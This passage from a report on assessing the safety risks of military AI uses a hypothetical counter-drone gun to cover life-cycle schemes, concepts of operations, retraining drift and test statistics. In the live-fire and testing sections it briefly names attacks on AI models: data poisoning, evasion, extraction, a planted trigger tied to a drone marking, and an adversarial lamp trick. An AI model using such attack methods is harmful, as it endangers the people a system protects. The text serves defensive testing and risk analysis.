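5. **Testing.** It tests the system against errors, attacks, drift and poisoned data.
6. **Integration and deployment.** It tests the system on the real hardware, trains users and sets up incident reporting.
7. **Use.** It monitors, retrains and, when necessary, rolls back or retires the system.

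SHIELD would probably reveal the lack of winter data earlier than the military standard would. Tradewind AI's checklist for the third phase covers whether the data represent the conditions of use, whether they have become stale and whether the programme needs to collect them again. This phase comes before development, so the company could still wait for snow and collect the data without redoing any training.

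Under Tradewind AI's guidance, risk assessment begins in the second phase, and the programme sets a regular schedule for repeating it. The tasks for testing (Tradewind AI's fifth phase) and deployment include updating the risk assessments. SHIELD thus treats risk assessment as an ongoing process.

### The IEEE framework for defence

An IEEE research group has proposed a life cycle specifically for military AI. IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024) is meant to help people identify the technical considerations behind legal requirements and determine who is responsible across a system's life. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark, lists the framework's nine stages and notes that they need not occur in order:

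1. Preparation before development begins
2. Research and development
3. Purchasing
4. Tests of whether the system works and meets its requirements
5. Considering the human, through education, training and the way people and system work together
6. Political and strategic questions
7. Command and control of whole operations
8. Use by units in the field
9. A review, followed by reuse or retirement

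*A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) also includes five activities that recur in every stage of its framework, among them risk assessment and "considering the human". The framework lists the second as a stage too, but it would be clearer as an activity only, because the gun's operators need training before deployment and again after each important change. Political considerations, which are also listed as a stage, aren't a period in a system's life either.

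Assaad and Hepworth reduce the nine stages to four: plan, design, develop and deploy. Their example is a network that helps a commander direct crewed and uncrewed vehicles. During planning, the team forecasts the risks, including delays in meeting legal requirements. During design, it adds the technical risks of each vehicle. During development, it reconsiders the likelihood and severity of the earlier risks based on the assurance it has gained or failed to gain. For the gun, the team would raise an optimistic early risk rating if the classifier failed its winter test, even though the hazard was already in the register.

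The retired US general Jack Shanahan wants DoD to adopt nearly the same nine stages. *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy* (Shanahan, 2025) suggests building on the senior reviews that DoD's autonomous weapons directive already requires before formal development and before fielding. Shanahan also wants a similar framework for the commanders who use the systems. This would help at the airfield, where the commander may decide in what weather the gun can fire but take no part in the development reviews.

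### How the schemes line up

The schemes match only roughly:

| Period | 15288's example stages | ISO/IEC 5338's example stages | MIL-STD-882E | SHIELD | IEEE framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | Concept | Inception | Materiel solution analysis | 1–3 | 1 |
| Building | Development | Design and development | Technology development; engineering and manufacturing development | 4 | 2, 3 |
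| Testing | Development | Verification and validation | Mainly engineering and manufacturing development | 5 | 4 |
| Producing and fielding | Production | Deployment | Production and deployment | 6 | No separate stage |
| Using and updating | Utilisation; support | Operation and monitoring; continuous validation; re-evaluation | Operations and support | 7 | 7, 8 |
| Retiring | Retirement | Retirement | Operations and support | 7 | 9 |

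The table omits the IEEE framework's fifth and sixth stages because they belong in every row. "Development" includes testing in 15288's example stages but not in SHIELD, so a contract that requires a risk assessment "by the end of development" should name the scheme it uses.

### Where a risk arises, where it shows and where it can be treated

No table could correctly put the missing winter images in a single row, because the gap arises when the company collects data, shows up in a winter test and harms people when the gun is in use. If the register lists the risk only under development, the airfield's staff may think it is no longer their concern. If it lists the risk only under use, the company may wait for a complaint.

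*Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem is common. It says that many of the most significant risks of military AI come from interactions between technology, people and institutions, and so don't fit into one engineering phase. It also says that engineers use "lifecycle" to mean a linear series of phases, while lawyers, ethicists and political scientists often mean a continuing interaction between everyone involved.

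The point about risks is convincing, but the contrast is too sharp. ISO/IEC 5338 allows stages to overlap, repeat or run in reverse, and 15288's processes can recur throughout a system's life, so engineers already have much of the flexibility that Dorsey and colleagues want. Problems arise when a programme treats the stages as a checklist and addresses each risk only once.

A register can avoid this by recording three places for each risk instead of one phase:

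| Risk | Where it arises | Where staff can detect it | Where somebody can treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier has seen no snow | Data collection | A check of image dates; a winter test; monitoring in use | Data collection and retraining; a ban on firing in snow |
| A new hospital brings more helicopters | Outside the programme, during use | Local planning notices; air traffic records | New operating rules; retraining; a fresh decision on the risk |
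| The operator confirms without looking | The design of the display; routine during use | Trials with operators; spot checks in use | A separate camera and more time to decide; training |
| An enemy studies the weights of a retired gun | Disposal | An inventory of every copy | Erasure before disposal; changes to the guns still in service |

The people who can detect a risk often cannot treat it. Airfield staff might be the first to notice that the classifier performs poorly in snow, but only the company can retrain it. In the meantime, the airfield's commander can stop the gun from firing, if given the authority to do so. The register should therefore list who will detect each risk, who will treat it, and how one will contact the other.

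Finding a problem early also leaves more choices. Before training, the company can collect more images or the programme can choose a jammer instead of a gun. After fielding, the programme can still retrain the classifier or restrict the gun, but every airfield that bought the gun may have to go without protection in the meantime.

A risk assigned to three phases may end up with no one responsible for it, which is one reason programmes prefer to assign each risk to a single phase. But the register can keep one owner for the whole entry and still list several checks, each with its own date. The owner would close the entry only when the treatment had worked in use, rather than at the end of the development phase.

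Dorsey and colleagues recommend keeping records from planning through to operational use, so that investigators can trace a decision after an incident. Suppose the company's engineers knew about the missing winter data and wrote "summer use only" in a test report. If the airfield never received that report, the records would at least show where the warning stopped. It would be better to state the limit as a condition of use in the ConOps, so that it reaches the airfield with the gun.

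### A model retrained every month

Suppose the company retrains the classifier on the first day of each month, using the airfield's recordings from the previous six months. The programme added snow images last winter and closed the register entry in March. Snow falls only from December to March, so the April to September recordings used to train the October version contain no snow. The old risk has returned, but it will not show in use until December.

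The programme would discover this problem in October, two months before the first snow, if it repeated the data check and a test on stored winter images with every new version. Any scheme that assigns the gap to the original development phase would miss it.

MIL-STD-882E doesn't specify whether monthly retraining counts as a design change. If it does, the nine hazard analyses that the task table ties to design changes would each apply 12 times a year, for a total of 108. If it doesn't, the table calls for none of them. Neither extreme makes sense. Since these tasks are optional, the programme could write its own rule into the contract. It might repeat the data checks and safety tests every month, but repeat a hazard analysis only when the gun's functions, data sources or conditions of use change.

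Such a rule could use a distinction from the defence part of the 24748 series. A "functional baseline" describes the performance a system must have and how to verify it, while a "product baseline" describes the detailed design at a particular time. Monthly retraining would change the product baseline but not the functional baseline, so engineers would compare every version with the same requirements, such as a maximum error rate on helicopters in snow.

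Comparing each version only with the one before it is dangerous because small changes add up. If the error rate on helicopters at dusk rose by 10% every month, each change might look unimportant, but the rate would more than triple in a year. For systems that need senior review under DoD's directive on autonomous weapons, variants are compared with what was approved. As Tradewind AI quotes the directive, a variant needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, so that it falls outside the approval. The programme should keep the approved version and measure every later one against it.

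The programme must also be able to replace a faulty version. ISO/IEC 5338 recommends an automated way to return to an earlier model, and suggests storing each model together with its training data. The gun's programme would need both. In December, the September version would be a poor replacement, because March is the only snowy month in its training data. The April version was trained on data from the whole winter but may not recognise drones that appeared in summer. Without a record of each version's training data, staff would have to guess which one to restore.

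The number of versions grows quickly if each gun learns from its own airfield. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that several copies of the same configuration may come to behave differently. Fifty guns that retrained separately every month would produce 600 classifiers a year, and testing one would give little evidence about the rest. A programme that can't test that many should send the same tested model to every airfield.

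### A commercial model that the military never saw being built

The schemes have a different problem if the company buys its classifier from a commercial supplier that keeps the training data secret. The classifier's development stage is then already over for DoD. The engineers can still analyse what the gun would do with a wrong label, but they can't check which aircraft the supplier left out of the data.

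Under SHIELD, programmes examine the data in the third phase and settle the terms of purchase in the fourth, but a supplier may not reveal anything about its data until a buyer has signed a contract. The gun's programme would need to bring some of the fourth phase forward and make answers about the data a condition of the purchase. Tradewind AI's list for that phase includes documentation, access for auditing the model and an agreement on who is accountable if something goes wrong. The programme should not give up access in return for accountability, which would apply only after a crash.

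ISO/IEC 5338 handles purchases better because its agreement processes can run at any time, and different organisations can own different parts of the life cycle. It extends acquisition to data, but says that contracts for datasets, and the rules for accepting them, are very hard to formalise. It also allows tailoring, in which an organisation leaves out a process that is irrelevant to the system and documents the reason. If the supplier refuses to reveal where its data came from, the required audit trail will be incomplete. The programme shouldn't describe that omission as tailoring, because data engineering is still relevant to the system.

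DoD's engineers can still test the finished model with their own recordings. MIL-STD-882E's software appendix suggests testing the inputs and outputs of commercial products, which doesn't require access to their code. Such tests could reveal that the classifier fails in snow, but they are much less likely to reveal a weakness that an attacker planted in the training data if it appears only when a drone carries a particular marking.

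The supplier may also change its model without telling anyone, which for the airfield amounts to retraining the classifier without any of the checks. The contract should therefore fix the version, require notice of any change and let the programme refuse it. It should also cover what happens if the supplier stops supporting the old version, because the programme might otherwise have to choose between an unsafe update and a classifier that nobody maintains.

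When the programme can't change the model, it has to treat the risk in other ways. It can add the transponder circuit, restrict the gun to conditions that its own tests cover, or buy a different classifier. Most of these choices are easiest before the purchase, so the decision to buy should have its own entry in the hazard tracking system, with any questions the supplier hasn't answered listed as open risks.

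## What a concept of operations must contain

A concept of operations (ConOps) describes how people will use a system. A programme that can't change a gun's classifier can still restrict where and when people use the gun, but only if the restriction reaches the staff at the airfield, so it belongs in the ConOps. Engineers also need the ConOps for their ratings, because how often the gun will encounter a helicopter depends on where it stands, and the classifier's grade depends on what the operator will do.

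### Documents with similar names

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard for requirements engineering, uses "concept of operations" for something broader than one system. *Concept of Operations (ConOps)*, an entry in the online systems engineering reference SEBoK, quotes the standard's definition, which describes a broad outline of "an organization's assumptions or intent" about an operation or series of operations. An air force might write one about protecting all its bases, with the gun as one of several tools.

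Under the same standard, a document that describes a single system from its users' viewpoint is a system operational concept, or OpsCon. DoD staff often call this a ConOps too. Project Performance International, a training firm, blames the confusion on a 1998 IEEE guide that used "ConOps" for a document about one system. ISO/IEC/IEEE replaced the guide with the first edition of 29148 in December 2011, but a conference poster from NDIA (2025) still defines a ConOps in the guide's words. The gun's ConOps is therefore an OpsCon in the standard's terms, and a contract that requires "a ConOps" should specify which document is required.

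Commanders also write a concept of operations when they plan a campaign. It outlines which forces will do what, and in what order. A plan to attack the enemy's drone factories might mention that guns protect the airfield, but it wouldn't describe the operator's display.

The operational design domain (ODD) is a term from automated driving. Koopman and Widen give the ISO 21448 definition, "specific conditions under which the system is designed to function". The ODD describes the conditions the system can handle, while the ConOps describes how people intend to use it. If the gun's classifier had no snow in its training data, its ODD should exclude snow, but the ConOps might call for protection all year. Comparing the two documents line by line would reveal this mismatch before winter.

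### The contents

The outline in the IEEE guide (1998) begins with the current situation and the reasons for changing it. It then covers the proposed system, scenarios of its use, a summary of its effects on the organisation and an analysis of the proposal. Starting with the current situation helps with risk assessment because an official can then compare the danger from the gun with the danger from drones if the airfield has no gun.

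Between them, that outline, NDIA's list and DoD's guidance call for six kinds of information:

- **Users:** who operates the system, what they do, and how much training and experience they have.
- **Missions:** what the system is for, and the phases of a typical task.
- **Environment:** the place, weather, traffic, threats and other outside conditions.
- **Modes:** the different ways in which the system can run, and who may switch between them.
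- **Support:** how staff will deploy, maintain, update and eventually retire it.
- **Limits:** the uses and conditions that the ConOps rules out.

Scenarios are the best check on the rest of the concept of operations. For example, a scenario in which three drones arrive together while an air ambulance is taking off shows that "the operator confirms each firing" may be less safe than it sounds.

### Which DoD documents call for one

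In DoD's public guidance, the main demand for a ConOps comes from testers. *CONOPS Guidance*, from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), says that every system should have a written ConOps or a mission profile. A mission profile lists the tasks a system will perform, with their timing and conditions. The programme's test plan should refer to whichever document it has, state how many systems a unit will use and highlight anything that could make testing difficult, such as special targets or ranges. DOT&E's *TEMP Format Part I*, a template for the test plan, also calls for a description of the intended users and their experience.

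These details affect what a test includes. One sample plan in DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions Examples*, for a ship that hunts submarines, includes neutral vessels so that the crew faces a realistic number of irrelevant contacts. A comparable test of the gun would include civil helicopters, but the testers would know how many to include only if the ConOps described the local traffic.

Policy also gives the ConOps some force. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, DoD Instruction 5000.89 requires a test plan or similar document before testing starts on any acquisition pathway. The plan must include the reasons for its test requirements, and the instruction lists the ConOps and the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) as example sources for those reasons.

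Under JCIDS, a council of senior officers reviewed what the services wanted to buy. DoD's leaders ordered it abolished in August 2025, after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a copy of the order dated 7 November, makes each service responsible for its own requirements and directs officials to remove references to JCIDS from acquisition policy. The order doesn't mention the ConOps, so the instruction on testing will presumably lose JCIDS as an example and keep the ConOps.

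The replacement took effect on 15 January 2026. *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a set of slides on the new process, explains that the services choose the format of their own documents and that the joint council requires only certain items of data. Each service now largely decides whether its requirements documents must include a ConOps and how detailed the ConOps must be. The order also directs the services to remove documentation that adds little value. Somebody who doesn't use a ConOps to rate hazards could think it adds little value, so safety staff should ask for it by name.

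Commanders in the field can also state a need directly, without a military service as sponsor, by specifying tasks, conditions and standards. The conditions would cover part of what a concept of operations covers, but the statement could still omit the operator's role.

In an ongoing conflict, officials aim to approve an urgent need within 15 days and field the first equipment within a year. According to the slides, they accept compromises in training for speed. A counter-drone gun might well be fielded this way, and its operator would then be a weaker safeguard than was assumed in the ConOps.

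### What the Responsible AI Toolkit asks

In the first phase of DoD's Responsible AI Toolkit, the team uses Tradewind AI's checklist to check whether it has begun a ConOps and whether it also needs a concept of employment, which gives more detail on how units will use the system. Related questions cover the limits of intended use, how the team will notice misuse, how much direct human control the system needs and when an automated decision requires approval. The team should update the ConOps as needed during testing and again at deployment.

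These are the right questions, but a team can answer "yes" to the first after writing only half a page. The toolkit reuses an example that DOT&E links to from its advice on test plans. That advice covers military systems in general, so a team with a learned model would still have to decide what to add. For the gun, the additions should include the kinds of aircraft and weather in the training data, the approved version of the classifier, and the person who may approve a different version.

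Updating the ConOps during testing is especially important for AI. DoD's guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems (2025) describes the development of these systems as closely coupled to the concept of employment, and says early test results should go to both the designers and the writers of that concept. Suppose a trial shows that operators need eight seconds to study the camera picture. The designers could fit a camera with a longer range, or the ConOps writers could rule out sites where drones appear with little warning.

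### A ConOps for the gun

A short version for the airfield might read as follows:

| Element | Text |
|---|---|
| Users | A trained operator on each shift, who answers to the airfield's commander |
| Mission | Stop small drones from damaging parked aircraft |
| Environment | A military airfield in peacetime. About 20,000 crewed aircraft pass each year, including two low-flying helicopters at dusk. Stray shells fall on fenced, empty ground |
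| Modes | Mode A only. The operator compares the classifier's label with a separate camera picture before confirming |
| Support | The company supplies each new version of the classifier, and the programme office approves it before use |
| Limits | No firing in snow, or when the camera or the transponder check is out of order |

The environment line determines the exposure (how many aircraft pass and of what kind), which affects the probability of a mishap. Assume, as before, that the classifier mistakes 1 in 10 million airliners and 1 in 1,000 low-flying helicopters at dusk for drones. It will then mislabel about 0.004 crewed aircraft a year, with the two helicopters accounting for half. If the operator confirms one wrong label in 20, the chance of a shootdown is about 1 in 5,000 per gun per year. That probability is Remote, so the risk is Serious. Over a 20-year life, the chance would be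 about 1 in 250, which is Occasional, so the risk would be High.

The line on the system's modes determines the human role, which in turn determines the software control category. If the operator has a separate picture, time to study it and an independent transponder check, the engineers can justify category 3 and a software criticality index of 2.

### Moving the gun to a city at war

Suppose only the environment line changes, to "a city in wartime". There are no airliners, but 1,000 military and medical helicopters fly low over the city each year. If the classifier's error rate for helicopters at dusk applied to all of them, it would mislabel one a year. If the operator still confirmed one in 20 wrong labels, the probability of shooting down a helicopter would be about 1 in 20 each year. Compared with the original environment, the gun would meet a twentieth of the traffic but be about 250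 times as likely to destroy a crewed aircraft.

Even that figure is probably too low. A drone flying at 30 metres per second takes over a minute to cover the last two kilometres to the airfield. In the city, it might come round a building 300 metres away and leave the operator ten seconds. Military pilots may also switch off their transponders so that the enemy can't follow them, which defeats the transponder check. The line on modes still describes a careful comparison with the camera picture, which is unrealistic now that the environment line has changed.

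| What staff assess | Airfield | City | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a shootdown | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | None |
| Probability per gun per year | 1 in 5,000, Remote | At least 1 in 20, Probable | Many more low-flying helicopters |
| Risk of a shootdown | Serious | High | The higher probability |
| Risk from stray shells | Low: $40,000 of damage, 1 chance in 200 a year | High: a death, with at least the same probability | People live where the shells fall |
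| Software control category | 3 | 2 | Less time, and transponders switched off |
| Software criticality index | 2 | 1 | The change of category |
| Shooting down a civil air ambulance | A mishap | A mishap and civilian harm | The standard's definition of civilian harm applies only during hostilities |

The gun and the classifier's weights are the same, but everything in the assessment changes except the severity of a shootdown. The new index also requires code analysis that nobody can complete for a learned model. A commander whose city is under attack every night might still decide to use the gun, and might be right. But the commander would be accepting two High risks, while the airfield's paperwork would show one Serious risk and one Low.

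The US Army's safety certificates have the same limit. According to Mutuel, they confirm that equipment is safe for soldiers who use it as intended and in the intended environment, so a certificate for the airfield would not cover the city. Mutuel's office lists the ConOps among the inputs to its risk assessments and wants to go further by assessing the risks of the equipment and the operation together. The command that receives the gun would then help monitor the risk, which would be useful because the unit that moves the gun is likely to know about the new surroundings before the engineers do.

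### Limits on paper and limits in the system

Because the ConOps affects the ratings, a programme can improve its ratings by rewriting the ConOps. Suppose the city version said, "The gun will not fire while a helicopter is within range." The rated exposure would fall to zero, even though the operator may not know that a helicopter is there, which is how the mishap happens.

A written limit is a procedure, the weakest kind of mitigation, so assessors should accept a lower exposure only if they have evidence that the crew can and will keep to the limit, or if the system itself enforces it. For example, the gun could check its position by satellite against a list of approved sites and lock itself anywhere else. Somebody would then have to change the list to move the gun to the city, which is a good time to ask for a new assessment.

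Koopman and Widen argue that the definition of safety for an autonomous vehicle has to include enforcing its operational design domain (ODD). Engineers have traditionally left enforcement to people, such as a pilot who decides not to fly in extreme weather. Without a pilot or driver, enforcement falls to the vehicle by default. It may need to refuse a trip outside its ODD and to respond safely if conditions change on the way.

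One cited case is a driving automation system that crashed into emergency vehicles at least 14 times, with 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall concerned a pattern of losses linked to poor enforcement of the operational design domain (ODD) and of driver attention, rather than one reproducible defect. Developers can list such a system's limits accurately and still let people use it outside them.

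Enforcement can cause harm too. Robotaxis that stopped because they couldn't handle a situation sometimes blocked emergency crews, and San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Locking a gun when snow begins to fall keeps it from shooting down a helicopter but also from stopping a drone. The gun's ConOps should therefore include what the airfield does next, such as switching on a jammer or moving aircraft into hangars. It should also list anyone who may override the lock, because a crew under attack will look for a way to do so.

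### A model with no fixed use

General-purpose language models are the hardest case for this approach. Suppose the airfield's staff get one. On Monday a mechanic uses it to summarise the gun's maintenance log, on Tuesday an officer has it draft a menu, and on Wednesday somebody pastes in a list of radar tracks and asks which ones look hostile.

The model's exposure and the human role depend on how it is used, so engineers can't give the whole model one meaningful rating. If they assume the worst possible use, even planning a menu needs the same checks as a weapon. If they assume a typical use, a high-risk request gets almost no checks. Routine tasks can also be dangerous, because a maintenance log summary that left out a faulty firing lock could get somebody killed.

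One solution is to write a ConOps for each use. This fits MIL-STD-882E, under which engineers already grade each function separately, and someone would have to examine Wednesday's request before the gun's crew relied on the answer. But if 200 offices each found five uses, DoD would have 1,000 documents to write, and a new version of the model could affect all of them at once. Staff would also find new uses faster than anyone could review them, and people who have to fill in a long form for a use as minor as a menu will soon copy the previous form.

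Mutuel warns that existing hazard analysis methods may not suit the flexibility and uncertainty in how people will use some AI systems.

The other solution is to enforce limits in the system, but this is much harder for a language model than for the gun. The gun can check its position against a map, but a language model usually has only the text it is given. A request to sort objects by speed and height could concern radar tracks or a museum catalogue. A filter would therefore miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones.

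Limits on what the model can reach are more dependable. If the airfield doesn't connect the model to the gun's network, the model can't send the gun a command, whatever anyone types. But no network barrier can prevent an operator from reading the model's answer and pressing the button.

DoD has published guidance for this kind of model. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a version of the Responsible AI Toolkit with assessments and tools for leaders of generative AI projects. The toolkit should work well for a team building an assistant for mechanics, because the team has a purpose to assess. It seems less suited to a general chat window, where each user chooses the purpose and may not think of their work there as a project.

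A workable compromise would combine the two solutions and group similar uses. The airfield could have one ConOps for office work that can't affect safety, and another for summaries of technical records, with a rule that a mechanic checks the original before acting. Any use that could influence a decision to fire would need its own ConOps and a full assessment, and the network would block the general model's access to the gun. Staff could review a sample of requests each month to find uses that no ConOps covers. The reviews would not catch everyone who pasted in radar tracks, but they would show the programme that people wanted a tool for this. The programme should then either assess one properly or explain to the crews why they can't have it.

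## Test evidence behind a risk rating

The concept of operations for the counter-drone gun specifies how often the gun will encounter a crewed aircraft. Engineers also need to know how often it will then fire by mistake, which they have to measure in tests.

### How engineers earn a cell in the matrix

Severity needs little testing, since shooting down a crewed aircraft, for example, can clearly kill people. To justify a probability level, engineers need a defined mishap, a defined exposure, and a count of trials and failures. From these they can calculate the highest failure rate that is plausible given the results, and choose the level that contains it. Using the best estimate instead would understate the risk, because after ten trials without a failure that estimate is zero.

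The level-of-rigor checks don't supply this rate, because they show only how closely engineers have examined the software.

### Developmental, operational and live-fire tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes three kinds of test:

- **Developmental:** contractors and government staff test the design before initial production or deployment.
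- **Operational:** the government tests whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions, before full-rate production or deployment.
- **Live-fire:** the government tests how well a system configured for combat survives attack, and how lethal it is.

In a developmental test, the company's engineers might run 10,000 recorded tracks through the gun's classifier. In an operational test, the airfield's own crew would operate the whole gun at dusk, with drones and helicopters in the air. Only the operational test would show how often a tired operator catches a wrong label.

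For aircraft, the US Air Force has traditionally run developmental and operational testing as separate phases. A system moves to operational testing when it passes developmental testing, and goes back if it then fails. The National Academies conclude that this sequence fails for AI, because developers have to keep retraining and re-evaluating a model as conditions change. A classifier retrained every month would have to restart the sequence each time.

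### What DoD requires of operational and live-fire testers

The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers every acquisition pathway. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the gun's classifier does. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error towards a goal) until test procedures for them mature. It therefore offers no guidance for an airfield that uses a general-purpose language model.

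Under the manual, a programme needs four sets of data:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Developers use it to tune the model | Developers and testers |
| Test | Measures the finished model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Measures how well the model would work in operation | Testers only |

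The independent set must share no examples with the other sets. It must resemble real operations and include conditions that are new to the classifier. If the company had the recordings in this set, it could tune the classifier until it passed, and a perfect score would show only that the classifier had learned those recordings.

Even if the test recordings are kept secret, they influence the model when testers tell the company which ones the classifier got wrong and the company retrains it to fix those errors. DoD wants the independent set to grow over time. The testers should also stop relying on recordings whose results the company has used.

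Testers must also evaluate the model inside the complete system. For example, the company might compress the classifier to fit the gun's small computer, and the compressed version could behave differently. Other measures include response time, how often the system does something unintended, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. For mode A, this last measure would replace the assumption that an operator confirms one wrong label in 20.

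Live-fire tests must include attacks on the AI itself. The Department of Defense (DoD) lists data poisoning (corrupting the data), evasion (deceiving the model), interrogation and extraction. The manual's glossary defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, which is an ordinary use of AI, not an attack. The gun's testers should instead use the definition in DoD's later guidebook for developmental testers, in which an enemy queries a model to work out sensitive information.

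The test plan must also include a way to detect changes in the design or environment that call for more testing. Testers must support ways to return to an earlier version of the model. The programme manager sets the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding.

The manual sets no maximum failure rate, minimum number of trials or required level of statistical confidence. The same thresholds would probably not suit both a map reader and a missile, but without any, a programme is free to propose only 50 trials for a gun. DoD bases the amount of testing on a risk assessment, which itself depends partly on test results. The gun's programme could avoid this circularity by basing the amount of testing on how severe a failure would be, which it knows before the first trial.

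### Why a good score can mislead

Test plans must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct. Precision is the share of "hostile" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of hostile drones that the classifier labels "hostile".

Suppose testers run the classifier on 1,000 tracks, of which 100 are drones. It labels 95 of the drones and five other aircraft as hostile. Its accuracy is 99%, and its precision and recall are both 95%.

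At the airfield, only one track in 1,000 might be a drone. Among 100,000 tracks, the same classifier would find 95 of the 100 drones but also label about 555 other aircraft hostile. Its recall would still be 95%, but its precision would fall to about 15%. None of the three measures is the probability of a mishap, so engineers can't copy any of them into the risk matrix.

### What DoD recommends to developmental testers

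The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams on the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

With many physical systems, engineers can test a few points and estimate the results in between. If a shell flies as predicted at 10 and 20 kilometres, it will probably do so at 15. A classifier that recognises a helicopter at 500 and 1,000 metres might still fail at 700. The usual methods for planning tests assume that results change smoothly between test points, so they tend to make a learned model look more predictable than it is.

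DoD therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Tests under a planned set of typical conditions can show the average. To find the worst case, testers search for failures, using each result to choose the next test. If the gun's classifier gives an uncertain result for a helicopter at 700 metres, they would test at 690 and 710 metres, then change the lighting.

DoD also advises testers to check what the developers are trying to maximise. In its example, a contractor is paid for detecting chemical attacks, so it trains a detector that raises too many false alarms to be usable. Paying the gun's company for each drone detected would similarly encourage it to label helicopters hostile when in doubt.

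### How many trials a rating needs

Suppose the airfield switches on the gun only during drone alerts, and the gun will face 200 of these engagements in its life. Under the standard's example bands, a lethal mishap counts as Remote only if its lifetime probability is below one in 1,000. Over 200 engagements, that limit works out to a failure rate of 5 in a million per engagement.

Testers then stage *n* independent engagements, and the gun never fires at a crewed aircraft. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

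(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so *np* is about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. This gives

p ≈ 3/n

For *p* to be 5 in a million, *n* must be about 600,000. At one engagement every ten minutes, day and night, the trials would take more than 11 years.

The table shows which rating a clean record can support:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound per engagement | Upper bound over 200 engagements | Level | Rating for a lethal mishap |
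|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 87% | Frequent | High |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 18% | Frequent | High |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | Probable | High |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.1% | Remote | Serious |
| 600 million | 1 in 200 million | 1 in a million | Improbable | Medium |

Three hundred live trials without a failure are not enough to exclude the worst probability level in the matrix. The gun may well be much safer than the upper bound suggests, but the programme has no evidence of that yet.

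The 95% is how often the test would catch a bad gun. If 20 companies each offered a gun that fired wrongly in one engagement in 100, about one of the 20 guns would get through 300 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the programme would then need about 950,000 trials to support the same rating.

The trials must also be independent. Testers could reach 600,000 trials by replaying 6,000 recordings 100 times each, but a classifier with fixed weights may give the same answer each time it gets the same recording. The testers would then have evidence equivalent to only about 6,000 trials, which is consistent with a lifetime probability of up to 10%.

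One advantage of the formula for learned models is that it doesn't assume smooth behaviour. The bound holds even if the classifier fails at 700 metres and works at 690, as long as the trials are a random sample of the engagements the gun will face.

### Getting by with fewer trials

Good information about air traffic can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If a crewed aircraft is nearby in only one engagement in 100, the gun can't shoot one down in the other 99, so the permitted failure rate when an aircraft is present rises to 5 in 10,000. Showing that the gun meets that rate takes 6,000 trials. If flights to a new hospital doubled the share of engagements with an aircraft nearby, the programme would need 12,000.

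Independent safeguards can reduce the testing needed even more. Suppose that the gun fires on an aircraft only if the classifier mislabels it and the transponder check also fails. If tests show that the classifier is wrong in fewer than one engagement in 1,000 and the transponder check fails in fewer than one in 200, the combined rate is below 5 in a million. Keeping 95% confidence in the combined result takes about 3,700 trials of the classifier and 740 of the transponder check, or roughly 4,400 in total instead of 600,000.

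Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are unrelated, so testers would have to test both safeguards together in the conditions most likely to defeat both, such as a helicopter at dusk with no transponder signal. The Department of Defense also warns that a monitor that can overrule a model requires more testing, including of whether it intervenes at the right moment.

Mathematical proof can sometimes replace trials. DoD recommends formal methods, which can in some cases calculate a limit on a trained model's worst error. For example, they might prove that no small change in brightness will alter the classifier's label for a given picture. But they cannot prove that the classifier recognises every helicopter, because nobody can specify exactly what a helicopter looks like.

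### What simulation adds

A computer that simulates one engagement per second could finish 600,000 in a week. It could also simulate events too dangerous or rare to stage, such as an airliner crossing the line of fire. Under the manual, test plans must include simulation for such conditions, and testers must check that the simulation represents the system and its surroundings accurately.

The results count towards a rating only if the classifier makes the same mistakes in the simulation as in the real world. A simulated helicopter may lack the glare, dirt and vibration that confuse a real camera. Even if testers staged 300 real engagements and the simulation predicted every result correctly, by the same 3/n formula the simulation could still be wrong in one engagement in 100. That is 2,000 times the permitted failure rate, and some of those errors could be wrongful firings. Running another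 million simulations wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because only real trials can show whether the simulation is right.

Simulation is better at finding failures than at proving there are none. If the classifier mistakes a simulated helicopter for a drone, testers can try to reproduce the error with a real helicopter. According to the guidebook, simulation is "not yet ready" for testing AI under realistic mission conditions, and simulations that DoD has approved for conventional systems will probably need new approval for AI.

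### When an enemy chooses the inputs

The 3/n bound holds only if real engagements resemble the trials, and an enemy can prevent that. Suppose the gun fires at an airliner only when a drone carrying a bright lamp flies just below the airliner. This might never happen by chance, so 600,000 random trials could all succeed. An enemy who discovered the trick could repeat it every night, and the failure rate would then depend on the enemy's skill rather than on the test record.

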